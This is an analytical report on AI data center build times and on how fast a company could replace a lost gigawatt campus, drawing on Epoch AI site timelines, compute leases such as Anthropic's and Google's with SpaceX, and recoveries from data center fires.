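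Identical buildings let crews and suppliers repeat their work, but they don't guarantee a fast build. The best evidence is a second Amazon campus, in Canton, Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* records that land clearing began in October 2023 and that five buildings were running by June 2025, almost 21 months later. Each building has about 57 MW of IT power, like those at New Carlisle, and Epoch AI believes both campuses use the same type of chip.

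The two campuses then grew at very different rates:

| Date | New Carlisle | Madison |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 398 MW | 284 MW |
| December 2025 | 626 MW | 284 MW |
| March 2026 | 910 MW (est.) | 284 MW |
| June 2026 | 910 MW (est.) | 284 MW |

Madison added no working buildings in almost a year, although the roofs of two more were complete by June 2026. Meanwhile, Amazon's Indiana site, which uses the same kind of building, gained 512 MW. The sources include no explanation for the difference. Amazon may have sent its crews and chips to Indiana first, or Madison's local utility may have had less power to offer. In June, Epoch AI forecast that the Madison campus would be complete by September 2026. By July, it had moved that forecast to March 2028.

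A fast build probably requires having chips in hand, but outsiders can rarely see when chips arrive. xAI, which took some chips from Tesla, and Amazon, which designs its own, both had early clusters running sooner than Microsoft did. Crews at xAI's sites and Abilene installed 17 to 26 racks a day, fast enough to fill a 100 MW building in weeks, so rack installation alone is unlikely to explain a wait of many months. A chip shortage could explain one, and none of the companies publishes enough delivery dates to rule that out.

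Permits delay a build most when the owner applies late. At Colossus 2, waiting for an air permit would have added about seven months, because xAI applied for it almost six months after clearing the land. At Prometheus, Ohio approved the Socrates North plant three months after crews began clearing land for the tents it serves. Amazon avoided some of the wait by starting work in Indiana before the county formally approved the project.

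Epoch AI assumes the same cost per gigawatt at every site, so its cost figures can't show whether the faster builders paid more. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could all afford a gigawatt campus, but they took between 16 and 42 months to run their first chips, so having the money isn't enough to guarantee a fast build.

Money could become more of a constraint. Epoch AI's research list, *AI data centers*, includes an August 2026 case study of Anthropic that concluded financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. But a June analysis on the same list found that capital spending at five of the largest cloud and internet companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026. A company in that position can still borrow to replace a lost site, but it can't pay for the replacement from its earnings alone.

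### What seven sites cannot settle

Sites started later were generally built faster, and start date predicts a site's speed about as well as any of these causes. Prometheus, started in 2022, took 42 months to run its first chips. The Fairwater sites, started in 2023, took 30 and 33 months. New Carlisle and Abilene, started in 2024, took 16 months or slightly more, and Colossus 2, started in 2025, took 8. Colossus 1 is the only clear exception.

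Some of that improvement is probably real. Meta cleared the first land for Prometheus before the AI boom, and QTS may have cleared the Atlanta site before it knew what Microsoft wanted. Owners who started later knew they were building for AI and had more reason to hurry.

But the pattern is also partly due to when the comparison was made. A site that began in 2025 can be finished by late 2026 only if its owner built it quickly. Epoch AI's timeline for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana starts in December 2024, two months before crews cleared land for Colossus 2, and doesn't show it running AI chips until January 2028. Once Hyperion and other slow projects are finished, recent sites will look slower on average.

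These builds don't include projects that were never finished. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) expects developers to build only half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, and half of those to reach their planned capacity. It therefore expects a quarter of the planned power to be in use, though this figure seems to leave out power from sites that open below their planned size. Even so, these forecasts suggest that an owner starting a gigawatt project today should allow for a substantial risk of getting less capacity than planned, or none.

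The causes also overlap too much to separate. xAI is the only builder here that converted existing buildings, and the only one that relied on temporary turbines and ran them before getting an air permit. No site used just one of these methods. We also cannot tell how much depended on xAI's managers, who could take chips from another Musk company and were willing to risk lawsuits. The estimate of four to seven months for a new shell comes from the records of individual buildings, so it is more reliable than any estimate based on comparing whole sites.

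### The first hundred megawatts and the last

Dividing a campus's capacity by its construction time doesn't show when the capacity arrives. If Microsoft completes Fairwater Wisconsin in May 2028 as projected, it will have added 2,263 MW of IT power in 1,765 days, or 1.3 MW a day. Abilene averaged 0.9 MW a day up to Epoch AI's estimated completion date. Wisconsin is the faster build by this measure, but it took twice as long as Abilene to get its first chips working.

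The table shows how long each site took to go from first operation to a gigawatt of facility power. It uses Epoch AI's dates for New Carlisle.

| Site | IT power at first operation | Months from then to a gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 239 MW | 6–8 |
| New Carlisle | 398 MW | 9 |
| Stargate Abilene | 103 MW | 12–14 (est.) |
| Prometheus | 76 MW | 15–21 (proj.) |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 MW | Up to 25 (proj.) |

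Owners get a lot of use out of a campus during those months. At Abilene, one building ran for about three months, then two for five months, four for almost four months and six for nearly two. By Epoch AI's dates, that made about 117,500 megawatt-days of capacity available before the last two buildings opened, as much as the finished campus would provide in nearly five months (143 days) at full capacity.

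But an owner may not be able to split a large training run across a few early buildings without slowing it down. If the run needs 500,000 H100e in one place, the date of the first hundred megawatts matters little. Abilene reached 500,000 H100e about eight months after its first hundred megawatts, and New Carlisle reached it about nine months after its first seven buildings.

### What the growing record says about build times

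In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the record for IT power at a single AI data center had doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. The records were as follows:

| Date | Site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion, Nebraska | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW |
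| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW |

The record quadrupled in a little over 22 months, so the first and last figures alone give a doubling time of about eleven months. Fitting a steady growth rate to all six figures gives ten months. With so few records, one late building can change the result. Colossus 2's estimated 1,246 MW at the end of November was slightly below the ten-month trend, which would have been about 1,400 MW by then.

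The trend shows that companies have completed larger and larger sites, but it doesn't show that they have built them faster. If every campus took exactly three years to build, and each year a company started one 2.3 times as large as the previous year's, the record would still double about every ten months. New Carlisle set three of the six records by opening more buildings on a site where crews had been working since February 2024.

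Construction has clearly sped up in one sense. The record grew by about 700 MW in 22 months, and neither New Carlisle nor Colossus 2 existed at the start of 2024. Builders had to work on many halls at once to move that fast. An organisation that built this way could use the same crews and suppliers to replace a lost site, if they weren't already committed to other projects.

Computing capacity has grown faster than power. Epoch AI's June data show the record for computing capacity doubling every seven months. Removing the Prometheus figures that Epoch later lowered doesn't slow the trend, because Colossus 2 has since passed a million H100e. Papillion had about 340 H100e per megawatt of IT power in August 2024, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2 in June 2026. With the newer chips, an owner could match Papillion's computing capacity on about 68 MW, so a two-year-old site may be much easier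 to replace than its power capacity suggests.

Epoch AI's projections imply that the power record will grow more slowly from here. They show it rising from 946 MW in June 2026 to 2,263 MW at Fairwater Wisconsin in May 2028, which would mean doubling about every eighteen months. But Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to a gigawatt in under sixteen months, so a company could begin a larger campus in early 2027 and still set the record before Wisconsin is complete.

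## Regaining capacity without a new site

A company that loses a data center may be able to replace the computing capacity without building anything, by taking over chips that another company can spare. In the best-documented transfer of this kind, Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would use all of Colossus 1, which xAI had taken about fifteen months to bring to its present size. Anthropic was short of chips because demand for Claude had outgrown its supply, not because it had lost a data center, but a company that had lost one could try the same thing.

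### Half a million H100e in under two months

Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* quotes Anthropic's announcement that it would get more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month". Epoch AI therefore assumes that Anthropic began using the site on 1 June, 26 days after the announcement. Satellite images can't confirm this, because a data center looks the same from above no matter who is using its chips.

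The lease grew within two weeks. On 20 May, Tom Brown of Anthropic posted that the company would also add GB200 capacity at Colossus 2 throughout June, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). SpaceX's revised prospectus, quoted by Heffernan, gives a total of about 325,000 chips across the two sites, so roughly 100,000 are at Colossus 2.

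Willison (2026) quotes the original prospectus, which set the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX handed over the capacity. If the full fee applied only once all the capacity was available, Anthropic had all 325,000 chips by the end of June, 55 days after the first announcement.

By Epoch AI's figures for both sites, those chips come to about 530,000 H100e and 560 MW of IT power, or nearly 800 MW of facility power. That is slightly more computing capacity than the first four buildings at Abilene, which took about two years to build, counting from land clearing.

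| Route | IT power | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leases Colossus 1 | 340 MW | About 26 days from the announcement |
| Anthropic leases Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | About 560 MW | About 55 days from the announcement |
| xAI builds Colossus 2, to the second stage | 490 MW | 402 days from construction start |
| xAI builds Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 454 days from construction start |
| Amazon builds New Carlisle, first seven buildings | 398 MW | 500 to about 600 days from construction start |
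| Crusoe builds Abilene, first four buildings | 412 MW | About 720 to 740 days from construction start |

The table measures the two leases from their announcement, so it leaves out negotiating time. Neither company has said when talks began. Musk was still publicly calling Anthropic a threat to Western civilization in February, so serious talks probably started after that. Even if they began on 1 February, Anthropic would have gone from first conversation to a working site in four months, about as long as xAI took to get its first 100,000 chips running in the same building.

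Four months is also much less time than Anthropic usually takes to get chips. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Amazon and Google reportedly couldn't deliver capacity under their existing agreements with Anthropic soon enough to meet demand, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026).

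Renting capacity quickly was expensive. If SpaceX charges the same for each H100e at both sites, about $650 million of the monthly rent is for Colossus 1. Epoch AI estimates that the site cost $12.9 billion to build, so the rent would equal the construction cost after about 20 months. The rent also covers electricity and staff, which an owner would pay for separately. A company that rented for a year while it rebuilt would spend about 60% of the cost of a new site on rent.

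### How long a tenant can keep the chips

Under the original agreements, either side could end the lease on 90 days' notice. Musk said in a 28 May post that this was SpaceX's choice, and described the deal as "a 180-day lease with a 90-day notice for mutual cancellation thereafter" (quoted in NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date*, 2026). He promised Anthropic a reasonable way out but warned that SpaceX might need the chips back if computing capacity became very scarce.

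Read literally, Musk's description means Anthropic is guaranteed at least 270 days. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* instead describes an initial three months followed by the 90 days' notice, which adds up to the 180 days Musk mentioned. The shorter reading seems more likely because it explains both of his numbers.

A tenant in this position gets capacity sooner but may lose it. The 90-day notice period is shorter than the time xAI needed to get its first 100,000 chips running at Colossus 1, even in an existing building. If SpaceX had given notice, Anthropic could not have built a replacement in time and would have had to find another lease.

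The two companies have since enlarged the arrangement and made it somewhat more secure. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX over terms that run into 2029, according to its prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX completes delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Neither side can cancel before January 2027 under some of the agreements and March 2027 under others. After that, the 90 days' notice applies again, so Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that the earliest possible end dates for the leases fall between late April and late June 2027.

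The extra $1.85 billion a month would pay for about 480,000 more chips at the first lease's average price per chip. SpaceX is unlikely to have had that many idle chips, so it probably had to build much of the added capacity. Anthropic's wait for the later chips therefore depends on how fast SpaceX can build, and December is seven months after the first announcement.

It is unclear whether Anthropic will keep the leases. On 11 November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts circulated online. It claimed that the SpaceX contract would not last beyond mid-2027. A week later, Musk said Anthropic had told him it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) notes that Musk's statement describes possible demand and that there is no order or delivery schedule. Nobody had reported a cancellation notice by mid-November.

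### Google's lease

Google signed a similar agreement with SpaceX on 5 June 2026. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes SpaceX's filing from that day, in which Google "agreed to pay us $920 million per month from October 2026 through June 2029". In return, Google gets about 110,000 Nvidia chips and the equipment around them. The payments total $30.4 billion over 33 months.

SpaceX had until 30 September to provide Google with the agreed number of chips, with a one-month grace period, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). That deadline gave SpaceX 117 days to provide a third as many chips as Anthropic was due to get in 55 days. Fortune (2026) describes both deals as renting out unused capacity, but the longer schedule suggests that SpaceX still had to install at least some of Google's chips. SpaceX says it took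 91 days to bring the first cluster of this size online at Colossus 2, and 64 days for the second.

SpaceX seems to have delivered at least part of the order. In October, Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) listed Google, Anthropic and a smaller developer, Reflection AI, among the customers whose contracts bring SpaceX revenue. Revenue from Google doesn't show whether all 110,000 chips were ready on time, because the contract also called for Google to pay a reduced fee before October.

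Google pays about $8,400 a month per chip, while Anthropic pays about $3,800 under its first lease, mostly for older H100s and H200s. If Google's chips are as powerful as the ones at Colossus 2, Google pays about 40% more than Anthropic for the same computing capacity. Google signed a month later, when SpaceX may have been able to charge more. Other differences between the contracts could also affect the price.

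According to The Next Web (2026), Google called the lease "bridge capacity" for rising demand from business customers of its Gemini models. Google is one of the largest owners of data centers and designs its own AI chips, yet it rented from a competitor to get capacity it needed within months.

### The expansion at Abilene

OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene campus from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts of facility power, but decided to put the additional capacity at other locations. Microsoft then took over the expansion by partnering with Crusoe, the campus's builder, for the adjacent 900 MW site, as Epoch AI reported in April 2026.

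Microsoft got a place to build and a developer with crews and suppliers nearby, but no working chips. Taking over such a project can save the months otherwise spent finding land and hiring a builder, and perhaps some of the wait for power. The new tenant still has to wait for construction, which took about sixteen months for the first building at Abilene.

OpenAI's decision also shows how a company with several projects can move capacity between them. In April, Epoch AI counted six other Stargate sites in the United States with work under way. The developer of one, in Shackelford County, Texas, had promised to hand over its first building in late 2026, and filings for another, in Milam County, suggested October. If OpenAI lost a site shortly before one of these handovers, it could try to send replacement chips to the new building. This would restore the lost capacity sooner, but the work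 planned for that building would have to wait, and OpenAI would still have less capacity than it had expected.

### What a transfer depends on

SpaceX had unusually good reasons to rent out its chips. It had moved its own training to Colossus 2, according to a Reuters report cited in The Insider's *Anthropic договорилась о сделке со SpaceX Илона Маска*. That left Colossus 1 free. Its AI business had lost about $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and SpaceX was about to go public. By early June it had rented or promised 435,000 chips to Anthropic and Google, about two thirds of the roughly 670,000 that Epoch AI's figures imply it had at the two Memphis sites in mid-June.

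Few other owners are likely to have so much spare capacity. Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, according to a confidential version of its prospectus described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). About 80% of that spending either can't be canceled or is owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. If other developers have similar contracts, most large clusters already have a customer committed to paying for them. A newcomer would have to persuade that customer to give up its place, which would be expensive if demand for advanced AI exceeds supply, as Anthropic expects.

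A lease also moves capacity from one user to another without adding any. A single company that lost a gigawatt could outbid others for what was available, but if several companies lost sites at the same time, they would compete for the same spare chips, and most would have to build replacements.

The tenant's software has to run on the landlord's chips. A program written for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium won't run at full speed on Nvidia's chips until engineers adapt and test it. Anthropic had already done much of this work. It uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has built its own system for distributing work among them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). A developer that had used only one kind of chip would need either a landlord with the same kind or extra time to convert its software.

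The network matters most for training, because the chips keep pausing to exchange results and a few slow connections hold up all of them. Ten clusters of 20,000 chips in different cities therefore can't easily do the work of one cluster of 200,000, even with the same total H100e. Microsoft is trying to overcome this with fibre links between its Fairwater sites, but it designed those sites to work together. A tenant that rents whatever is available will probably get sites that weren't designed to be connected.

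Colossus 1 is one of the better sites to rent for training because it has about 230,000 chips in one building. It isn't ideal, because it mixes three types of Nvidia chip and, if the rumours Lockwood mentions are true, its four halls may not work as a single system. SpaceX says in its prospectus that closely integrated clusters make training more efficient and stable, but the company was advertising its own product and gives no measurements for Colossus 1.

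In its announcement, however, Anthropic said the chips would directly improve capacity for Claude's paying subscribers, and it doubled some of their usage limits at the same time. Answering users' questions is much easier to spread across sites than training, since each request needs only a small group of chips. The lease is therefore good evidence that a company can quickly replace the capacity it uses to serve customers, but weaker evidence that it could resume a very large training run.

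A rented site could still help with training indirectly. Anthropic manages its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it can move customers' requests to the rented site and use the freed chips for training. By the estimate in Tom's Hardware, serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026. So if the company lost its main training site, moving all of that work to rented chips would free at most about a quarter of its original capacity, and some of those chips might be in the wrong place for training.

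### Recovery after two data center fires

No gigawatt AI site has been destroyed, so the closest examples are fires at ordinary data centers. On 10 March 2021 a fire in Strasbourg destroyed SBG2, a five-storey data center owned by the French hosting company OVHcloud, and damaged part of the building next to it. OVHcloud had to cut the power to its two undamaged buildings there, and millions of websites went offline.

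The undamaged buildings came back into service over the following weeks. OVHcloud provided replacement servers at its other data centers for many of the customers whose servers had burned, which was easier because it assembles its own servers. Customers with a recent copy of their data elsewhere could start again on the new machines, but some had kept their backups on the same site and lost all their data.

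A battery fire at the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon on 26 September 2025 destroyed 96 government systems. Officials counted 709 systems that had stopped working in total, as the rest depended on the same building's power and cooling. Most came back within about seven weeks, and the last were restored around the end of the year. The government planned to move some of the destroyed systems to another of its data centers, in Daegu. It couldn't recover about 858 terabytes of civil servants' files from a storage system that had no outside backup.

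In both cities, much of the lost capacity was in equipment that the fire hadn't touched. An AI campus could have the same weakness if its buildings share a substation or a gas plant. At Abilene, losing the one-gigawatt substation could stop several undamaged buildings, and the owner would need transformers rather than chips to restart them. Separate buildings and power supplies would limit the damage, and the surviving halls could restart much sooner than a new campus could open.

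The recovery times don't carry over well to a gigawatt campus. Most websites and government services run on a small number of ordinary servers, which a hosting company can fit in wherever it has room. A gigawatt campus has hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, more than any landlord is likely to have free in one place. But an AI developer has far fewer separate systems to restore than a government. It needs its software, its training data and the latest saved copy of the model. If it keeps copies of these at a second site, it can resume training as soon as it has enough connected chips. If the only copies burn with the building, it also has to repeat the training.

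## How fast a well-funded actor could rebuild a lost gigawatt

An owner that can't rent enough chips has to rebuild, and how long that takes depends mostly on what is still usable. If only the chips are gone, the owner still has a finished building with power and cooling. If the whole campus is gone, the owner has to start from the beginning, as Amazon and Crusoe did when they cleared their land, but with drawings and experienced crews.

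### A simple model

Crews and suppliers can work on the shell, power, cooling and chips side by side, but the racks can start running only when all four are ready, so:

rebuilding time = longest of the times for shell, power, cooling and chips + time for installation and commissioning

Suppose the shell takes 5 months, the cooling 6, the chips 6 and the power 11, and installation takes another 3. Power takes the longest, so the owner waits 11 + 3 = 14 months.

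The builds at xAI, Meta and Abilene suggest these times for each task:

| Task | Time | Where measured |
|---|---|---|
| New shell | 4–7 months | Prometheus, Colossus 2, Abilene |
| Rented turbines | 3 months for a first cluster, about 11 for a gigawatt | Southaven |
| Cooling | 3–6 months | Colossus 2 |
| Installation and commissioning | 2–3 months per 110,000 chips | Colossus 2 |

This estimate assumes that replacement chips start to arrive six months after the order, the typical lead time Epoch AI gives for tens of thousands of GPUs, and then arrive fast enough to keep the crews busy. It also assumes that large transformers arrive within a year. These come from stock or another project, because a newly ordered one can take up to five years, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

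A gigawatt here means facility power. At Colossus 2, that would be 714 MW of IT power, or about 332,000 chips, so the owner would have to replace the equivalent of about three of xAI's 110,000-chip clusters.

The rebuilding time starts when site work begins and the owner orders the chips. It excludes finding a site, which took xAI only weeks in Memphis but took Amazon more than eight months in Indiana.

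The formula understates the time needed for indoor work because it treats all power and cooling work as overlapping with construction of the shell. At Abilene, the first racks arrived about six months after the first shell was finished. Where whole buildings took longer than the formula implies, the upper estimate is the measured time.

### Estimates for four kinds of loss

| What the owner has to replace | What survives | Months with chips in hand | Months with a six-month wait for chips |
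|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | Shell, power and cooling | 2–9 | 8–15 |
| One building of a campus | Other buildings and the site's power supply | 6–16 | 8–16 |
| Whole campus, on bare land | Plans, crews and supplier contracts | 20–30 | 20–30 |
| Whole campus, by several retrofits with rented turbines | Plans, crews and supplier contracts | 5–16 | 8–16 |

If only the chips are lost, the time depends on how many crews can work at once. Colossus 2's clusters took 64 and 91 days. At that pace, three crews working in parallel could finish in two to three months, while one crew filling the halls one after another would need six to nine. At the pace of Oracle's deliveries to Abilene in the summer of 2026, a gigawatt would take seven to eight months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues allow about a year for an ordinary 100 MW data center to go from first operation to full capacity. xAI and Oracle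 have shown that faster work is possible, but a less experienced owner might need the full year.

The wait for chips matters more than the time needed to install them. If replacement chips took 12 to 18 months to arrive, which is how far ahead Anthropic normally buys capacity, refilling an intact gigawatt campus would take 14 to 27 months, almost as long as building a new one. Newer chips would help a little, because the owner could match the old computing capacity before every hall was full.

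Losing one building matters much less on a campus with many. Each building at Abilene has an eighth of the site's capacity and took about sixteen months from land clearing to operation. The faster end of the range assumes a simple shell like Meta's tents or xAI's Minihard, and an installation crew as quick as xAI's. It also assumes that the lost building didn't contain electrical equipment the rest of the campus needs. Microsoft would be more exposed in Wisconsin, where a single building held all of the site's 369 MW in mid-2026.

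New Carlisle and Abilene, which took 25 to 30 months to reach a gigawatt, are the best guides for a whole campus on bare land. The lower figure of 20 months adds seven months for new shells to Colossus 2's schedule. No company has done that, but each step is documented. Chips don't affect the estimate because they arrive long before the last halls are ready.

This range applies to a fast builder. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the typical American project at 24 months from approval to first operation, not including the year of ramp-up. They start counting once a developer has its permits and a power source, so the 24 months also leave out some of the early work. An owner who stopped to redesign, as Microsoft did, or whose power plants ran late, as Meta's did, could take nearly five years.

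Retrofits are the quickest way to replace a whole campus. Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt after 13 to 16 months, mostly in two converted warehouses. An owner who fitted out several buildings at once could in principle be faster. If the owner already had the chips, the formula gives five months. But a second buyer would probably need longer than five months to find a gigawatt of turbines, so the upper half of the range is more likely. To replace a campus that had been used for very large training runs, the new sites would also have to be close together or joined by a special network.

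### Counting the capacity that returns early

One way to account for a staged opening is to count the lost capacity in days of full operation. A day with nothing running counts as one full day lost, and a day at half capacity counts as half a day.

On Epoch AI's dates, Colossus 2 had no capacity for 233 days, 239 MW for the next 169 and 490 MW for another 70, and then reached 946 MW. An owner who lost 946 MW and rebuilt it on that schedule would lose:

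233 + 169 × (946 − 239)/946 + 70 × (946 − 490)/946 = 233 + 126 + 34 = 393 days of full capacity.

Abilene's eight buildings have equal capacity, so the sum uses eighths. By Epoch AI's dates, the site had no buildings running for 483 days, one for 89 days, two for 150, four for 110 and six for 52:

483 + 89 × 7/8 + 150 × 6/8 + 110 × 4/8 + 52 × 2/8 = 741 days of full capacity.

The same method gives results for New Carlisle, up to its first 910 MW, and for two of the smaller losses:

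| Rebuild | Days until complete | Days of full capacity lost |
|---|---|---|
| One of Abilene's eight buildings, in sixteen months | 483 | 60 |
| Chips only, after a six-month wait | 247–456 | 247–365 |
| Whole campus at Colossus 2's pace | 472 | 393 |
| Whole campus at New Carlisle's pace | 773 | 631 |
| Whole campus at Abilene's pace | 884 | 741 |

At all three whole sites, opening in stages recovered only 16 to 18% of the construction time. Most of the loss comes from the long first period when nothing is running, so an owner in a hurry gains more from getting the first large cluster working a month sooner than from finishing the last building a month early.

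The uncertain dates don't change the totals much. If Abilene's last two buildings started on 18 November instead of 1 November, the loss rises by four days. If Colossus 2's first cluster started in mid-January 2026, which is consistent with Skidmore's date, the loss rises by about three weeks.

The method has bigger weaknesses than the dates do. It assumes that each stage switches on all at once and that the lost site had been running at full capacity. It also values a megawatt equally in a small early cluster and in a finished campus, but a company whose training run needed every chip would lose the full 472 or 884 days. The count starts at land clearing, so it excludes any time spent choosing a site.

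Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data center about $543 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value, which scales to about $5.4 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's figures put the cost of everything except the computers at around $10 billion per gigawatt, so an owner could pay 50% more for the building, power and cooling and still gain by finishing a year sooner. The Phillips-Robins model describes a new investment that starts late, and an owner who has already promised the capacity to customers would have even more reason to pay for speed.

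### Why a second build could be faster

The owner of a lost campus already has a working design, so it can avoid a long pause for redesign like Microsoft's in Wisconsin. Having a design would save much less time compared with Abilene, where Crusoe kept the same design throughout.

Experienced crews help mainly by being available, since there is little evidence from Abilene that practice alone speeds up construction. An owner with several contractors already hired can start on several buildings at once without spending months hiring.

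Faster permitting could save more time. An owner rebuilding the same equipment on the same land may be able to reuse an old permit, or at least the studies behind it. In Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, the researcher Konstantin Pilz calls permitting the main reason the United States isn't building power plants much faster, and Yusuf Mahmood of RAND, a policy research organisation, says executive and legislative action together could speed it up dramatically. Neither estimates how many months this would save, but at a site like Colossus 2, faster air permitting would save about seven months at most.

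### Why it could be slower

None of the seven measured sites began with a damaged building on it. Investigators might first close the site, and crews would have to make the ground safe and remove debris before rebuilding. An owner with spare land could avoid most of this by building next to the old campus, which would also be close enough to use the old substation if it survived.

Insurers might pay late or not at all. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that many commercial policies exclude losses from armed conflict. They cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after war broke out there in 2026, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. At that rate, insuring a $30 billion campus would cost $1.5 billion, if any insurer would cover that much. A company such as Microsoft could start rebuilding with its own money, but a developer that relies on lenders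 might have to wait until they were satisfied.

Competitors would also hold much of what the owner needed. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies have little reason to give a rival their places in the queue for new chips. xAI's parent company controls a large part of the mobile turbine fleet and is still building, so it has little reason to give up turbines either.

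The owner might lose the replacement as well. If each new campus had a one-in-four chance of being lost just as it was finished, the owner would need an average of 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33 attempts, which would raise the average time from 24 months to 32. Splitting the replacement across several smaller sites would reduce the damage from a second loss. Even the fear of another loss could slow the work. In their scenario for a long war in the Gulf, Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that projects in the United Arab Emirates take a year longer and that everything except the computers costs 20% more, though they say good data on the war's effects is hard to find.

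How fast a campus could be rebuilt depends largely on how many other owners have also lost one. If only one company lost a campus, it could buy in an otherwise normal market and might well rebuild faster than a first build. If several owners lost campuses at once, rebuilding could take longer than even the upper ends of the estimates.

### An American company on its own

The four ranges fit a large American company best, because they come from records set by American companies. The speed of a rebuild would still depend on the company. Amazon could move its own chips and crews between sites, while a developer that mostly rents data centers would depend on its landlords' priorities.

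OpenAI would also lose a larger share of its capacity. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's total disclosed power capacity into about 1.7 million H100e. A campus with the computing capacity of Abilene's eight buildings would account for about 60% of that. OpenAI could keep serving customers or training at close to its usual scale, but it would struggle to do both until the replacement opened.

### With government backing

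A government can decide who gets scarce equipment, though it can do little to speed up physical steps such as the setting of concrete. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president put orders for national defence ahead of a supplier's other orders. If the government used that power to send the next chips off the production line to one owner, the wait for chips could almost disappear, and refilling an intact gigawatt data center with chips would take two to nine months instead of eight to fifteen.

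Redirecting turbines would help with retrofits. Three copies of Colossus 2's first cluster, built side by side, would take about eight months if each took 233 days, as xAI's did. On bare land, a gigawatt would take nine to twelve months if crews worked on every building at once, with four to seven months for the shells and then the 150 days that Epoch AI allows for fit-out. Finishing in twelve months would take about 12,000 people if the job needed as much labor as 5,000 people could supply over Abilene's 29 months. This plan would leave no room for unexplained delays in indoor work like Abilene's, so 12 to 24 months is more believable.

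According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, most large transformers in North America are imported, and manufacturers make each one to order. An American priority order can't put a customer first at a foreign factory. The government could instead take transformers from other projects, but that would delay those projects.

The federal government also has no standing arrangement for this kind of recovery. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that "continuity of compute", keeping AI data centers running through a disruption, is now critical to the nation, but notes that the data center industry isn't a designated critical infrastructure sector, the status that triggers federal coordination. Officials would have to work out who was in charge while the owner was trying to rebuild. The Justice Department's attempt to end the NAACP's suit against xAI suggests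 that an administration might at least help a builder in court.

### A Chinese company

A Chinese company could get electricity more easily but would find it much harder to get chips. The best-documented example is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI reported on 6 November 2026 that the campus had an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the land clearing at the campus to October 2023. The first building was running 20 months later, in June 2025, with 42 MW of IT power. By August 2026, 34 months after the clearing, the campus had 170 MW and 81,000 H100 equivalents. New Carlisle took slightly less time to reach an estimated 1,037 MW. Epoch AI estimates that a building at Horinger takes about two years on average to go from the start of shell construction to running near full capacity.

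A shortage of chips explains at least part of the difference. *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish article from Xataka, reports Epoch AI's finding that four buildings at Horinger, three of them operating, have 286 MW of cooling and that the substation can supply 304 MW. Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of the rack space holds servers, based on a reported figure for the wider Horinger area, which suggests that something other than power is limiting the campus.

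The chips Huawei does have are also less efficient. Horinger gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt of IT power, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2. Huawei would need about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power to replace the 1,112,000 H100e that Colossus 2 had in June 2026 with Horinger's mix of chips.

It would also need far more chips than it can easily make. According to ServerNews, Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei produces in 2026 to have less than 4% of the computing capacity of the chips Nvidia ships. The main shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said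 in September 2026 that the company couldn't even meet demand in China.

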